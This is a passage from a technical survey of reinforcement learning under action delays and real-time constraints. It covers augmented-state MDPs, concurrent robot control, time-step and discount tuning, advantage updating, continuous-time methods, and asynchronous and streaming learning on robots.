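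They go further in theory than in the algorithm, arguing that an agent can reach the maximum reward from the latest observed state alone, without the queue, if its rule for choosing actions can change from one time step to the next. For any policy, they construct such a rule that chooses each action as often as the policy does after each observed state. But the reward depends on the state in which the action takes effect, which also depends on the actions in between.

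In a small invented game, a lamp is red or green with equal probability. An agent with a one-step delay must name the lamp's color twice, earning 1 point for each correct answer. The lamp has a 10% chance of changing color before the first answer takes effect. After that answer is scored, the lamp switches to the color the agent named. An agent that remembers its pending answer averages 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 points. An agent that sees only the lamp can average at most 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, even with a different rule for each answer, because the color it sees when choosing its second answer may not be the one it just named. The claim therefore looks too strong. Delayed-Q doesn't depend on the claim, because its forward model takes the pending actions as input and in effect compresses them into one predicted state.

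Some of the loss remains whatever the agent knows about its queue. Derman and colleagues give an example with two states, in which the environment switches to the other state with probability p at each step, regardless of the action. The agent earns 1 point whenever its action matches the current state. For p of at least 0.5, the best average reward per step with a delay of m steps is

(1 + (2p − 1)^m) / 2

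Without delay, the agent always scores. With p at 0.9 and a 6-step delay, it scores 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing the pending actions wouldn't help, because they don't influence the state here.

### Delays that vary

Over a wireless link, the number of pending actions changes from moment to moment. To handle this, Ramstedt and colleagues use a state with four parts: the latest observation, the last K actions, the age of the observation in steps, and the delay of the action that last influenced it. K is the longest total delay the system allows for. The state includes the two delays because the list of actions alone doesn't show how many of them have already affected the observation. Most have if the observation is fresh, but few have if it is old.

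Ramstedt and colleagues recorded the Wi-Fi delays between a computer and a flying robot, and some reached one second. At 20 milliseconds per step, covering those delays would take a queue of 50 actions. But a packet that late is nearly always useless, because newer packets have overtaken it. If both sides keep only the newest information, delays longer than 80 milliseconds almost never matter, and cutting them off had no visible effect on performance. The designer can therefore choose K, though both sides must timestamp their packets so that the agent can work out the delays.

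The Delay-Correcting Actor-Critic (DCAC) algorithm extends RTAC's way of reusing experience to several steps. If the total delay is 5 steps, a new action can't affect any of the next 5 observations. DCAC can therefore take a stretch of 5 steps from its memory, replace the actions in the queue with ones the current policy would choose, and still treat the recorded observations and rewards as valid. It learns from the whole stretch at once, which shortens the path between an action and its first visible effect.

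DCAC's advantage over SAC grew with the delay. It was slight at one step, where DCAC is the same as a basic version of RTAC, clear at 3 steps, and large at 5. DCAC also did best with the recorded Wi-Fi delays, but no algorithm learned Ant, and only DCAC made real progress on HalfCheetah. SAC received the same augmented state as DCAC in all these comparisons, so giving the agent a correct MDP is necessary but doesn't guarantee that a standard algorithm will learn well in it.

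### Choosing the next action while the last one is still running

A robot arm's action is often a movement that takes time, such as "move the gripper 10 centimeters forward". Under blocking control, the arm finishes the movement and comes to rest before the agent observes the scene and chooses again. Under concurrent control, the agent observes and chooses while the arm is still moving, and the new movement interrupts the old one.

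Xiao, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking While Moving*, model this as a delay shorter than one step. Let H be the time between observations and τ the time the agent needs to observe and choose. The long-run reward from one observation onward then has three parts:

- the reward from time 0 to τ, while the old action continues
- the reward from τ to H, under the new action
- the value of the situation at time H

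If τ is 0, this is ordinary turn-based interaction. If τ equals H, the new action has no effect until the next step, as in the real-time MDP. Xiao and colleagues prove that Q-learning, the method that learns q from experience, keeps its convergence guarantee if q also takes τ and the previous action as inputs. On a real robot τ is hard to predict, so they propose using the vector-to-go instead, which is the part of the previous action that remains when the agent observes the scene. If a robot arm has covered 6 centimeters of a 10-centimeter movement, the vector-to-go is the remaining 4.

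They tested these inputs on a simulated arm that had to pick objects out of a bin. Every agent in this table paid a small penalty for each time step, to encourage speed:

| Control | Extra input | Successful grasps | Episode duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | none | 91.5% | 121 s |
| Concurrent | none | 83.8% | 97 s |
| Concurrent | vector-to-go | 92.6% | 83 s |
| Concurrent | previous action | 92.7% | 87 s |
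| Concurrent | both | 93.5% | 91 s |

Without extra information, concurrent control performed nearly 8 percentage points worse than blocking control. Adding either of the two inputs was enough to make up the difference, and the arm finished about 30% sooner than under blocking control.

On a real arm, the blocking agent succeeded in 81.4% of its attempts and the concurrent agent, with vector-to-go, in 68.6%. That drop of almost 13 points is considerable, though Xiao and colleagues call the rates comparable. But the concurrent agent needed only 11.5 seconds per attempt, compared with 22.6 for the blocking agent, so it made about 3.6 successful grasps per minute of execution, against 2.2. Concurrent control is therefore better if a failed grasp only wastes time, but blocking control is better if a failed grasp means a broken glass.

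Another Google study, *PI-QT-Opt* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), found that concurrent control lagged behind blocking control even in simulation. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on up to 297 kitchen tasks, using both QT-Opt, the basic algorithm from the grasping study, and a version with an added objective that rewards the network for capturing what will happen next. On tasks such as moving a can next to an apple, both versions learned faster and reached higher success rates under blocking control. Lee and colleagues explain that an agent choosing actions for a moving arm has to plan ahead implicitly, while a blocking agent acts in exactly the state it has observed. The added objective helped by a similar amount in both modes, even though anticipation matters more under concurrent control.

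Lee and colleagues still used concurrent control in all their kitchen experiments, because they wanted the real robot to move faster and react more quickly. Blocking control also requires the scene to stay still after the arm stops, as a can on a counter does. Xiao and colleagues point out that a ball in mid-air keeps moving while the robot chooses its next action.

### Whether an MDP is enough

Delayed problems can be rewritten as ordinary MDPs, at least when the delays are fixed or follow known probabilities. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed how in 2003, and Ramstedt and Pal's first theorem confirms it for the one-step case. A separate real-time framework therefore isn't needed to express these problems, which is an obvious objection to having one.

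But the rewriting hides useful structure. SAC treats the real-time MDP like any other environment with unknown rules. The designer knows some of those rules exactly, and RTAC and DCAC learn better because they use that knowledge. The objection also leaves out where the delay comes from.

In the rewritten MDP, the delay d is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the policy. The two smallest networks that Riemer and colleagues timed took 5 and 8 frames per action, so they lead to two different MDPs. Each MDP has its own best policy, but neither includes the choice between the two networks. The 5-frame MDP even allows policies that would need 8 frames to run. By putting d pending actions into the state, the designer accounts for computation time once, then goes back to treating the policy as if it answered instantly. Someone choosing a network or a processor must therefore compare several MDPs,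 which the theory of a single MDP doesn't cover.

Muppidi and colleagues (2026) show a case where the augmented state stops being practical. Their agent decides before each move how many frames to spend on planning, and a fast policy controls the game in the meantime. An augmented state would have to cover every possible planning time and track the current plan's progress. They instead use a semi-MDP whose actions are computations of different lengths.

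A semi-MDP belongs to the same family as an MDP, but nobody could have derived this one from the original game, because the game's rules don't cover which computations the agent can run or how long they take. Muppidi and colleagues had to add that information. Their model also leaves out the time needed to choose a planning time. They can ignore it because that choice takes one pass through a small network, which requires orders of magnitude less computation than the planning itself.

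## Choosing the length of a time step, and learning in continuous time

The number of steps in a delay depends on how long each step is. In a simulator someone has usually fixed that length already, but anyone who sets up a new robot has to choose it. The time between one of the agent's actions and the next is called the cycle time. If the cycle is long, an event can go unnoticed for most of it, and the agent can't make fine corrections. A short cycle lets the agent respond quickly, but each action lasts so briefly that its effect on the reward is hard to detect.

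### Cycle times on a robot arm

Mahmood and colleagues found that a time step could be too short or too long for their UR5 robot arm to learn well. Compared with their usual cycle of 40 milliseconds, the arm learned worse at 8 milliseconds, better at 80, and much worse at 160. They suggest that observations 8 milliseconds apart may be too similar for the agent to perceive any change. At 160 milliseconds, control is coarse and data come in slowly, since a 4-second attempt contains only 25 decisions.

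Long cycles also have an accidental benefit. To reach a distant target quickly, the arm has to build up speed, which takes many similar motor commands in a row. The control software resends the current command every 8 milliseconds. With an 80-millisecond cycle, one choice therefore produces ten identical commands, while an agent with an 8-millisecond cycle has to learn to make the same choice ten times.

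Mahmood and colleagues kept the learning algorithm's settings the same at every cycle time, so their comparison can't show whether 8 milliseconds was a bad cycle time in general or only with those settings. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, separated these two explanations. They used SAC and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that repeatedly collects a batch of fresh experience and uses it to improve the policy. In simulation, they kept the physics at a fixed 2-millisecond step and repeated each action for as many steps as the cycle required, because changing the physics step could have changed how the simulated arm moved.

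On a simulated reaching task, PPO with its usual settings learned well at a cycle time of 16 milliseconds and failed at 4. One likely reason is that a batch of 2,000 samples covers 32 seconds of experience at 16 milliseconds but only 8 seconds at 4. Farrahi and Mahmood therefore made the batch size inversely proportional to the cycle time, so that every batch covered 32 seconds, and scaled the smaller batches used for each update in the same way. PPO then learned at every cycle time they tried.

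The same correction worked on a real UR5. PPO's usual settings worked well with a 40-millisecond cycle but significantly worse with a 10-millisecond one. With batches of 1,600 samples instead of 400, the 10-millisecond agent ended up performing as well as the 40-millisecond one or slightly better, over five runs of 100 minutes each. At least on this task, much of the apparent disadvantage of a short cycle came from using settings chosen for a longer one.

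### How far ahead the agent looks

The right value for the discount factor γ also depends on the length of a time step. Most algorithms multiply a reward by γ for every step until it arrives, so later rewards count for less. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ at 0.99, that is 100 steps, or 10 seconds if a step lasts 0.1 seconds. If the designer cuts the step to 0.01 seconds and leaves γ unchanged, the agent looks only 1 second ahead. Keeping the 10-second horizon requires a γ of 0.99^0.1, or about 0.999.

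The general rule is to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old one, which preserves the old horizon whether or not it suited the task. Farrahi and Mahmood found that, with a 16-millisecond cycle, SAC learned the simulated reaching task best with γ at about 0.851, a horizon of only 0.1 seconds. For balancing a double pendulum at the same cycle time, the best value was 0.9987, or about 12 seconds. The usual 0.99 gives 1.6 seconds, which is too long for the reaching task and too short for the pendulum. On the reaching task, applying the rule to 0.99 gave worse results at short cycle times than keeping γ at 0.99.

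They recommend tuning γ at one cycle time and then scaling it for others. On the real arm, the best value for SAC at 40 milliseconds was 0.9227. When they lengthened the cycle to 120 milliseconds, the rule gave 0.9227³, or 0.786, a value few people would think to try, and the arm performed almost as well as before. With γ at 0.99 it did clearly worse, and longer training didn't close the gap. For PPO, they apply the rule only when the cycle gets longer, because raising γ for shorter cycles hurt performance.

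### Why short steps hide the better action

Short steps cause a problem for Q-learning and related algorithms that no choice of γ or batch size can fix. These algorithms choose actions by comparing action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the long-run reward from taking action a for one step in state s and following the policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the long-run reward from following the policy right away. The two differ only in what the agent does during the first step, so the shorter the step, the closer they are.

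Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let δ be the length of a step, r the reward per second, F(s, a) the velocity at which action a moves the state, and τ the horizon in seconds. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) δ + e^(−δ/τ) V(s′), with s′ ≈ s + F(s, a) δ

The first term is proportional to δ. The state moves a distance proportional to δ, so V(s′) differs from V(s) by a similarly small amount if V is smooth. The discount e^(−δ/τ) differs from 1 by about δ/τ. Together these give

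Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δ)

where O(δ) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. In the limit, Q equals V for every action and contains no information about which action is best.

Suppose one action is better than another by 1 unit of reward per second, in a state worth 50. Their action values differ by 0.1 with steps of 0.1 seconds, but by only 0.001, or 0.002% of the state's value, with steps of 1 millisecond. A neural network whose estimates are off by up to 0.02 always ranks the two actions correctly at the longer step. At the shorter step, its errors can be twenty times the difference, so its ranking is close to random. Each wrong choice then loses only 0.001, but the agent makes a thousand choices per second, so choosing at random loses about half a unit of reward every second.

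The theorem assumes that V is smooth, but in some tasks it isn't. Tallec and colleagues give the example of a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. At the boundary between states that need an extra swing and states that don't, even a very short push can determine whether the extra swing is needed.

Short steps also weaken exploration. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action on a small fraction ε of the steps. Suppose ε is 10% and a random action pushes a cart left or right with equal probability. With 0.1-second steps, about one push per second is random, and it typically shifts the average push over that second by 10% of full force. With 1-millisecond steps, about a hundred pushes per second are random, but they mostly cancel out and typically shift the average by about 1%. Tallec and colleagues prove that as the steps shrink toward zero, the randomness averages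 out and the agent follows a fixed path. They instead use noise that drifts gradually, so that a push to one side lasts long enough to have an effect.

### Learning the advantage instead

The remedy is older than deep learning. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, proposed storing the state value and the difference between actions separately, and dividing the difference by the step length:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / δ

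A is called the advantage. V is the value of acting optimally, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. In the example above, the worse action has an advantage of −1 at any step length, because the difference in value (0.1 or 0.001) is divided by the step length (also 0.1 or 0.001). A network that estimates A directly doesn't have to find a tiny difference between two large numbers.

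Baird compared the two methods on a simple control problem. The state is a single number, the action is the speed at which it changes, and the penalty grows with the square of each. The table gives the number of learning steps each method needed to find the best policy to three decimal places:

| Step length (time units) | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
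| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.001 | 9,032 | 216 |
| 0.0000003 | about 34.7 million | 216 |

The tuning favored Q-learning, since Baird searched exhaustively for its best learning rate and only roughly for the rates of advantage updating. But the constant figure of 216 steps would not hold on a real machine. The program drew a new random state at every step, whereas a robot has to travel from one state to the next. In 216 steps of a millisecond each, a robot arm would barely move. Harmon, Baird and Klopf, in *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, found the same pattern in a contest between two players who steer continuously. Advantage updating converged at every step length they tried, but Q-learning stopped converging when the steps became small.

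Tallec and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks as Deep Advantage Updating. One network estimates V and another estimates A, and the algorithm trains V + δA to match the observed rewards. This doesn't determine V and A uniquely, because adding an amount to A and subtracting δ times that amount from V gives the same total. The algorithm therefore subtracts the estimated advantage of the policy's own action from that of every action, which forces the policy's own action to have an advantage of 0. It also makes the learning rate proportional to δ. Steps a tenth as long produce ten times as many updates per second, so each update has to be a tenth of the size. As δ approaches 0, the networks' weights can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time if the learning rate shrinks more slowly than δ, and they stop changing if it shrinks faster.

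Tallec and colleagues compared their algorithm with DDPG, a standard relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, on five simulated tasks. Step length had little effect on their algorithm's results for a pendulum, a two-legged walker and the four-legged Ant. DDPG got worse as steps shrank on Ant and HalfCheetah, and less stable on the pendulum, even though they had corrected its discount factor. The cart-pole results were too noisy to interpret, and on HalfCheetah the new algorithm was also sensitive to step length.

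### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation

Baird's method still takes steps, and only makes its estimates independent of their length. Doya (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*, started from a model without steps. The state moves at velocity F(s, a), and the agent collects reward at a rate r(s, a). The best possible state value then satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, a standard result of control theory:

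V(s)/τ = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + ∇V(s) · F(s, a) ]

Each term is a rate, in units of reward per second:

- r(s, a) is the reward the agent collects now.
- ∇V(s) · F(s, a) is the speed at which the agent's prospects improve. ∇V(s) is the slope of the value function, and F(s, a) is how fast, and in which direction, the action moves the state along that slope.
- V(s)/τ is the rate the agent has to earn, in immediate reward and better prospects together, to justify the value V(s) when it discounts the future over τ seconds.
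- maxₐ selects the action for which reward and improvement add up to the most.

In the turn-based equation, the best value of a state is the reward over the next δ seconds plus the discounted value of the state the agent reaches. Subtracting V(s) from both sides, dividing by δ and letting δ go to zero gives the equation above.

With a state value of 50 and a horizon of 10 seconds, the left side of the equation is 5 units per second. Suppose one action earns 2 units per second and raises the value of the agent's state by 3 per second. The sum is 5, so this action is optimal. Another action earns 3 units per second but raises the value by only 1 per second. It collects more reward now, but its sum is only 4. An action's advantage is its sum minus the left side, so the advantage here is −1.

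A learning algorithm can use the same balance to check its estimates. At every moment, r − V/τ plus the observed rate of change of V should be zero, and any remainder is an error to correct. If the agent also knows or learns how its actions affect the state's velocity, it can often calculate the best action from the slope of V with a short formula. It then doesn't have to search for the action with the highest advantage at every control cycle, which Doya notes can take a lot of computation.

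In Doya's simulations, a weak motor had to swing up a pendulum. A conventional algorithm with a discrete grid of states needed about five times as many attempts as a comparable continuous one. Both ran with the same 0.02-second step, and Doya attributes the difference to the continuous algorithm generalizing more smoothly across states. The result is therefore little evidence about continuous time itself. When a computer runs the continuous algorithm with a finite step, the algorithm becomes equivalent to an ordinary discrete-time one.

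Doya's basic equation assumes that the state moves without randomness. Random disturbances add a term that multiplies the strength of the noise by the curvature of V. For example, if V peaks where a pole is upright, random jolts in either direction lower the value, so the term is negative there.

Jia and Zhou (2023) built a learning theory for this noisy case in *q-Learning in Continuous Time*. They call the limit of (Q − V)/δ the "little q-function", as statisticians write f for the rate of change of a distribution F. The theory needs no step length until someone runs the algorithm, and it covers learning from data collected by a different policy. They also prove that an agent can improve its policy by choosing each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/λ), where λ sets how much it explores. With λ at 1, an action that is better than another by 1 unit per second is 2.7 times as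 likely to be chosen, at any step length. With the ordinary Q in the same formula and 1-millisecond steps, it would be only 1.001 times as likely.

### Continuous theory and discrete data

A real agent observes and acts at separate moments, even if its policy comes from a continuous-time theory. A policy that chooses at random can't draw a new independent action at every instant, because the resulting motion would not be mathematically well defined. Jia, Ouyang and Zhang (2025), in *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyzed the method programs use in practice, drawing an action at regular times and holding it until the next draw. If the dynamics are smooth enough, the average error compared with the continuous theory is proportional to the length of the time step. With less regular dynamics, the error shrinks more slowly as the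 step gets shorter.

Each measurement becomes less informative as time steps get shorter, which is a reason not to make them as short as the hardware allows. Suppose an agent wants to learn how fast a state drifts. The true drift is 1 unit per second, and random jitter typically moves the state by about 1 more unit over a second. In a step of 0.1 seconds, the drift contributes 0.1 and the jitter typically about 0.32, so a single measurement of the drift has a typical error of 3.2. Averaging 1,000 measurements reduces the error to 0.1. In a step of a millisecond, the drift contributes 0.001 and the jitter about 0.032, so a single measurement has a typical error of 32. After 1,000 measurements the error is still 1, as large as the drift itself. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100,000 measurements, or 100 seconds of data, the same amount of time as with the longer steps.

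*PhiBE* (Zhu, 2024) proves a trade-off of this kind for estimating the value of a fixed policy. Shorter sampling intervals bring the estimate closer to the continuous problem but make it noisier. The paper also shows that the usual turn-based equation for V is a relatively poor approximation when the reward changes sharply from state to state, and it proposes an alternative that uses the fact that the system moves smoothly. In Zhu's analysis, the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/δ, so steps a tenth as long require ten times as many samples. Earlier bounds grew with 1/δ⁴, so the same change in step length would require ten thousand times as many.

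Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data*, extended this approach from judging a policy to improving one. Their agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, such as a patient's glucose measurements, each giving a state, an action and the state one interval later. They replace the ordinary action value with one that equals V + τq, which doesn't collapse into the state value as the interval shrinks. In the running example, where the state value is 50, the worse action's value is lower by 10 whatever the interval. The agent learns only this one function, whereas Deep Advantage Updating and Jia and Zhou's method each learn two.

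Yao and colleagues find the same trade-off. With a fixed number of recordings, a shorter interval can produce a worse policy. Their guarantee is local and covers only functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, so it doesn't extend to neural networks trained from scratch.

### Letting the agent choose how long to hold an action

The best step length can also change within a single task. A robot that crosses an empty room to pick up a cup needs few decisions on the way and many at the end. If the trip takes 2 seconds and each step lasts 50 milliseconds, the robot makes 40 decisions. If it makes one decision to drive straight ahead for the first 1.5 seconds and uses 50-millisecond steps for the rest, it makes 11.

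A semi-MDP can describe this choice. Doya credits a 1995 paper by Bradtke and Duff with a method for learning state values in such problems. In the delayed semi-MDP of Riemer and colleagues, the gaps between actions come from slow computation, but here the agent picks them. Its choice consists of an action a and a duration d, with the value

Q(s, a, d) = R(s, a, d) + e^(−d/τ) V(s′)

where R is the discounted reward collected while the action runs and s′ is the state when it ends. The discount has to depend on the elapsed time. If the agent applied the same discount to every decision, a goal three long actions away would look closer than the same goal thirty short ones away, even if both routes took equally long, and the agent would learn to prefer long actions for no good reason.

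Holding an action for longer also makes its effect easier to see. An action that is better by 1 unit per second gains 0.5 units over half a second, even if the time step is one millisecond. But the agent then has more options to choose from, since 4 actions with 5 possible durations make 20 combinations. Learning about them takes more data, some of which the agent can get without extra trials, because a one-second hold with observations along the way also shows what a half-second hold would have done.

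The main risk is that the agent ignores new observations while it holds an action. If someone steps in front of the robot just after it commits to 1.5 seconds of driving, the robot takes at least that long to respond. A designer can cap the duration or let new observations interrupt the action. Interruption keeps the reaction time short only if the agent keeps processing observations during the hold, which uses some of the computation that holding the action would have saved.

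### Continuous time still leaves out computation

Continuous-time models let the world move smoothly, which makes them look like a cure for the turn-taking assumption. But they usually keep the part of it that matters most for a slow agent. Tallec and colleagues write the policy as a(t) = π(s(t)), and Doya's formulation has the same form. The action at time t depends on the state at that same instant, so the agent computes it in no time at all. If the computation takes h seconds, the equation should be

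a(t) = π(s(t − h))

A shorter time step is equivalent to a shorter reaction time only if h is zero or shrinks with the step. Tallec and colleagues describe the two as equivalent without this condition, but a network that needs 50 milliseconds to choose an action will take that long at any step length.

Shorter steps can even make such a delay harder to handle. With a 50-millisecond inference time, the augmented state contains 1 pending action if a step lasts 50 milliseconds, 5 if it lasts 10, and 50 if it lasts 1. In the continuous limit, it contains the agent's choice at every moment of the past 50 milliseconds. The Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation above then no longer applies as it stands, because its V depends only on the present state s.

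Farrahi and Mahmood acknowledge this limit of their study, which assumes that one pass through the policy network always fits inside the cycle. On the real arm, they used a 40-millisecond base step because SAC updates its networks at every step, and those updates also had to fit inside a cycle.

If an agent finishes one computation before starting the next, its cycle time can't be shorter than its slowest computation or longer than the reaction time the task requires. A cycle close to the lower limit leaves only one pending action to account for and avoids needlessly small differences between actions, provided the designer adjusts the discount and batch size to match. No cycle time will work if the task requires a reaction within 100 milliseconds and the network takes 150 milliseconds to choose an action.

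## Keeping learning and slow inference from blocking action

Most agents do all their work in one loop, so an agent that is busy learning can't act, and one that is still choosing an action can't observe anything new. The easiest way to shorten the wait is to swap the order of two steps, while the most demanding ways require many more processors or a different kind of network.

### Acting before learning

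In Hallway World, the SARSA agent turns late partly because it stops to learn when it has already decided to turn. SARSA's update needs the next action as an input, so the agent must choose that action before it learns, and nothing it learns in the meantime can change the choice. Holding the action back gains nothing. Travnik and colleagues therefore proposed Reactive SARSA, which takes the action first:

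| Line | SARSA | Reactive SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | observe S, choose A | observe S, choose A, take A |
| 1 | take A | observe R and S′ |
| 2 | observe R and S′ | choose A′ |
| 3 | choose A′ | take A′ |
| 4 | update Q(S, A) | update Q(S, A) |
| 5 | S ← S′, A ← A′ | S ← S′, A ← A′ |

The update on line 4 is the same in both:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A) ]

where α is the learning rate.

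In Hallway World, Reactive SARSA would turn between t_c and 5t_c late, compared with 2t_c to 6t_c for SARSA. The difference is always the length of one learning update, so it matters most when learning is slow. Suppose an update takes 500 milliseconds and everything else is almost instant. Either agent may take up to 500 milliseconds to observe an event, or 250 on average. Reactive SARSA responds as soon as it observes the event, but SARSA learns for another 500 milliseconds first, so its average response time is 750 milliseconds.

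Travnik and colleagues tested this on one joint of a robot arm. The joint rotated at constant speed until, at a random moment, the agent's observation changed from "Normal" to "Emergency". The agent had to learn to stop the arm, and it lost more reward the longer the emergency lasted. To imitate an agent with more to learn, they added delays to the learning step. The longest delay, 500 milliseconds, was about the time their hardware would need to update 150,000 predictions about the arm. Reactive SARSA reacted significantly faster at every delay. Its median reaction time was about half the added delay, as the calculation above predicts.

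In a second experiment, the arm moved toward an egg, and four participants pressed a button to stop it. Their aim was to leave the smallest gap they could without letting the arm hit the egg. The agents had already learned to stop on a signal, and each learning step took an extra 50 milliseconds. Participants didn't know which algorithm was running. Over 80 attempts with each algorithm, standard SARSA had more than four times as many failed stops as Reactive SARSA. Reactive SARSA also did about as well as a hard-wired stop, but that comparison is less reliable because participants used the hard-wired stop only in their first 10 attempts, while they were still practicing.

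The reordering needs no extra hardware, so it suits small computers with a single core. But the agent still can't observe anything during an update, and it takes no more actions per second than before.

### Moving learning to its own process

If updates are long, they have to leave the loop altogether. Yuan and Mahmood (2022), in *Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Control of Physical Robots*, compared agents that learn inside and outside the loop on a UR5 arm with a camera at its tip. The arm had to learn from images to approach a red target on a monitor. In one task, Reaching, the target stayed still, and in the other, Tracking, it kept moving. Yuan (2021), in a master's thesis of the same title, lists how long each part of the SAC algorithm took:

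| | Baseline | High resolution | Large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 160 × 90 | 320 × 180 | 160 × 90 |
| Samples per update | 128 | 128 | 512 |
| Choosing an action | 2 ms | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Drawing samples from memory | 21 ms | 44 ms | 86 ms |
| Updating the networks | 24 ms | 65 ms | 68 ms |
| Handling robot and camera data | 5 ms | 6 ms | 5 ms |
| Total | 52 ms | 118 ms | 161 ms |

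Choosing an action takes less than 4% of the total time in every column, but a sequential agent has to fit the total into each cycle. The camera delivers an image every 40 milliseconds, so the sequential agents ran with cycles of 80, 120 and 200 milliseconds. The asynchronous agents ran with 40-millisecond cycles in all three settings.

One asynchronous version ran acting and learning in separate processes. The acting process sent its experience to the learning process, which sent back new network weights. Another version also split learning into two processes, so that one prepared the next batch of samples while the other updated the networks with the current batch. With large batches, this reduced the time per update from 154 milliseconds, the sum of the two steps, to 86 milliseconds, the time taken by the slower step.

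In the baseline setting, the sequential agent did about as well as the asynchronous one, although it acted half as often. It fell far behind in the other two settings, and its performance dropped more in Tracking than in Reaching. With large batches, the two-process version also got noticeably worse, but the three-process version did not.

The sequential agent may have done worse partly because of its settings. Yuan used a discount factor of 0.99 at every cycle time, and in Farrahi and Mahmood's experiments that choice clearly hurt SAC at a 120-millisecond cycle. Better tuning might therefore have narrowed the gap, but with large batches the sequential agent would still have taken only 5 actions per second, compared with 25.

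In *Synchronous vs Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning in a Real World Robot*, Parsaee, Shahriar and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on a different arm, a Franka Emika Panda, with 25 runs per setting instead of 5. Asynchronous learning did clearly better even with small images, where its cycle was 40 milliseconds against 75 for sequential learning. With large images, the asynchronous agent collected more reward than the sequential one despite making fewer updates, so extra updates can't explain its lead. Parsaee and colleagues credit its faster responses and its larger number of samples, 108,000 per run against 54,000. A shorter cycle changes both, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The team couldn't explain why the asynchronous agent made so few updates, but they suspect slow data transfer between the processes.

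A separate learner can also update too fast. In Yuan and Mahmood's baseline setting, the learner could make updates much faster than the arm produced new data. This risked settling early on a mediocre policy, so they allowed only one update per action. If the learner is slow, the acting process keeps using outdated weights. In either case, the learner trains on experience from earlier versions of the policy, so Yuan says the approach requires an off-policy algorithm with a memory of past samples.

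### Planning in the background

Some agents learn a model of how the environment responds to their actions and use it to plan. They usually need far less experience than agents without a model, but both learning the model and planning with it are slow. Hester, Quinlan and Stone (2011), in *A Real-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Robot Control*, divided this work among three threads:

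- The action thread stores the latest experience in a list, notes the current state, and immediately returns the best action found so far for that state.
- The model thread copies the current model, updates the copy with everything in the list, and then swaps it for the original.
- The planning thread simulates possible futures from the current state, over and over, and improves its estimates of the actions' values.

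The planner has often found a good action for a state before the agent reaches it, because many of its simulations from the previous state passed through that state.

Hester and colleagues first measured how this affects reward in a simulation that could pause while the agent computed. The task was mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A sequential agent that planned exactly took 1,541 seconds to finish its first attempt. One that planned approximately took 142 seconds, and the three-thread agent took less than 20. At 25 and 100 actions per second, the three-thread agent earned significantly less reward over the first five attempts because it acted on less complete plans. At 10 actions per second, it did not do significantly worse than the sequential agent with approximate planning.

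All three threads shared one processor core in those tests. With a core for each thread, the agent at 25 actions per second beat the approximate sequential planner on attempts 3 to 14, even though that planner had unlimited time to update its model.

The three-thread agent then controlled the pedals of a real car, an Isuzu VehiCross, making 20 decisions per second. After 18 attempts, or three minutes of driving, it could accelerate from 2 to 5 meters per second and hold that speed accurately. In a simulation of the car, the sequential agents did worse. The pedals stayed where they were while an agent computed, so the same action changed the speed by a different amount each time, which made the task harder to learn.

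### Learning from each sample once

Making each update small can also keep learning from blocking action. Drawing samples from memory took 86 of the 161 milliseconds in Yuan's large-batch setting, and an agent that learns from each sample once, as it arrives, doesn't need that step. SARSA and Q-learning originally worked this way, but such streaming methods have been unstable with deep neural networks.

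In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) made three popular algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning), learn from one sample at a time on 58 Atari games or 50 simulated control tasks. The typical score was close to that of random play, even with the best of 30 settings for each task.

Their remedy, Stream-X, scales observations and rewards to a standard range, keeps the signals inside the network on a steady scale, and starts with few connections between units so that early updates interfere less with each other. It also limits the size of every update. If u is the change the algorithm proposes for a weight w, then

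v ← max(βv, |u|)

w ← w + α u / (v + ε)

where v is a slowly fading record of the largest recent proposals, β sets how slowly it fades, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Since v is never smaller than |u|, one surprising sample can't move any weight by more than α. In ordinary training, averaging over a batch gives similar protection.

With one fixed configuration per algorithm, Stream-X often matched algorithms that learn in batches. It also stores no past experience, so it doesn't train on outdated samples when the environment changes. In one test, the floor under a simulated four-legged robot switched between grippy and slippery every 2 million steps. A Stream-X agent recovered after each switch, while SAC collapsed after the first and never recovered. Old samples in SAC's memory could explain the initial collapse, but its scores stayed low long after new samples had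 replaced them, so there must be another cause as well.

A streaming agent also needs little memory. Another Stream-X agent learned Pong from images on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. Storing a million of those small images would have taken about a gigabyte. The agent's win rate rose from about 45% to 97%. The game ran on the same chip, so the result is evidence about memory more than reaction time.

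Learning can still delay action in a streaming algorithm. In the pseudocode for Stream-Q, the version based on Q-learning, the agent chooses its next action, learns, and only then takes the action. Acting before the update, as in Reactive SARSA, should therefore shorten its reaction time too.

### Staggering copies of a slow model

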